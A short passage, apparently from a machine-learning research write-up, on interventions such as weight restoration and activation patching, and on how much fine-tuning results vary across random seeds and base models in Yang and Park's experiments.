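Restoring weights and patching activations require no further training, so they are the easiest interventions to try first. Tests that repeat the fine-tuning should use several random seeds and, where possible, more than one base model. In Yang and Park's experiments, models with nearly the same pre-training loss ranged from 7% to 50% accuracy on the mixed-city test, and the pre-training seed usually mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed. A result from one base model may therefore not hold for another, even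 one trained on the same data.
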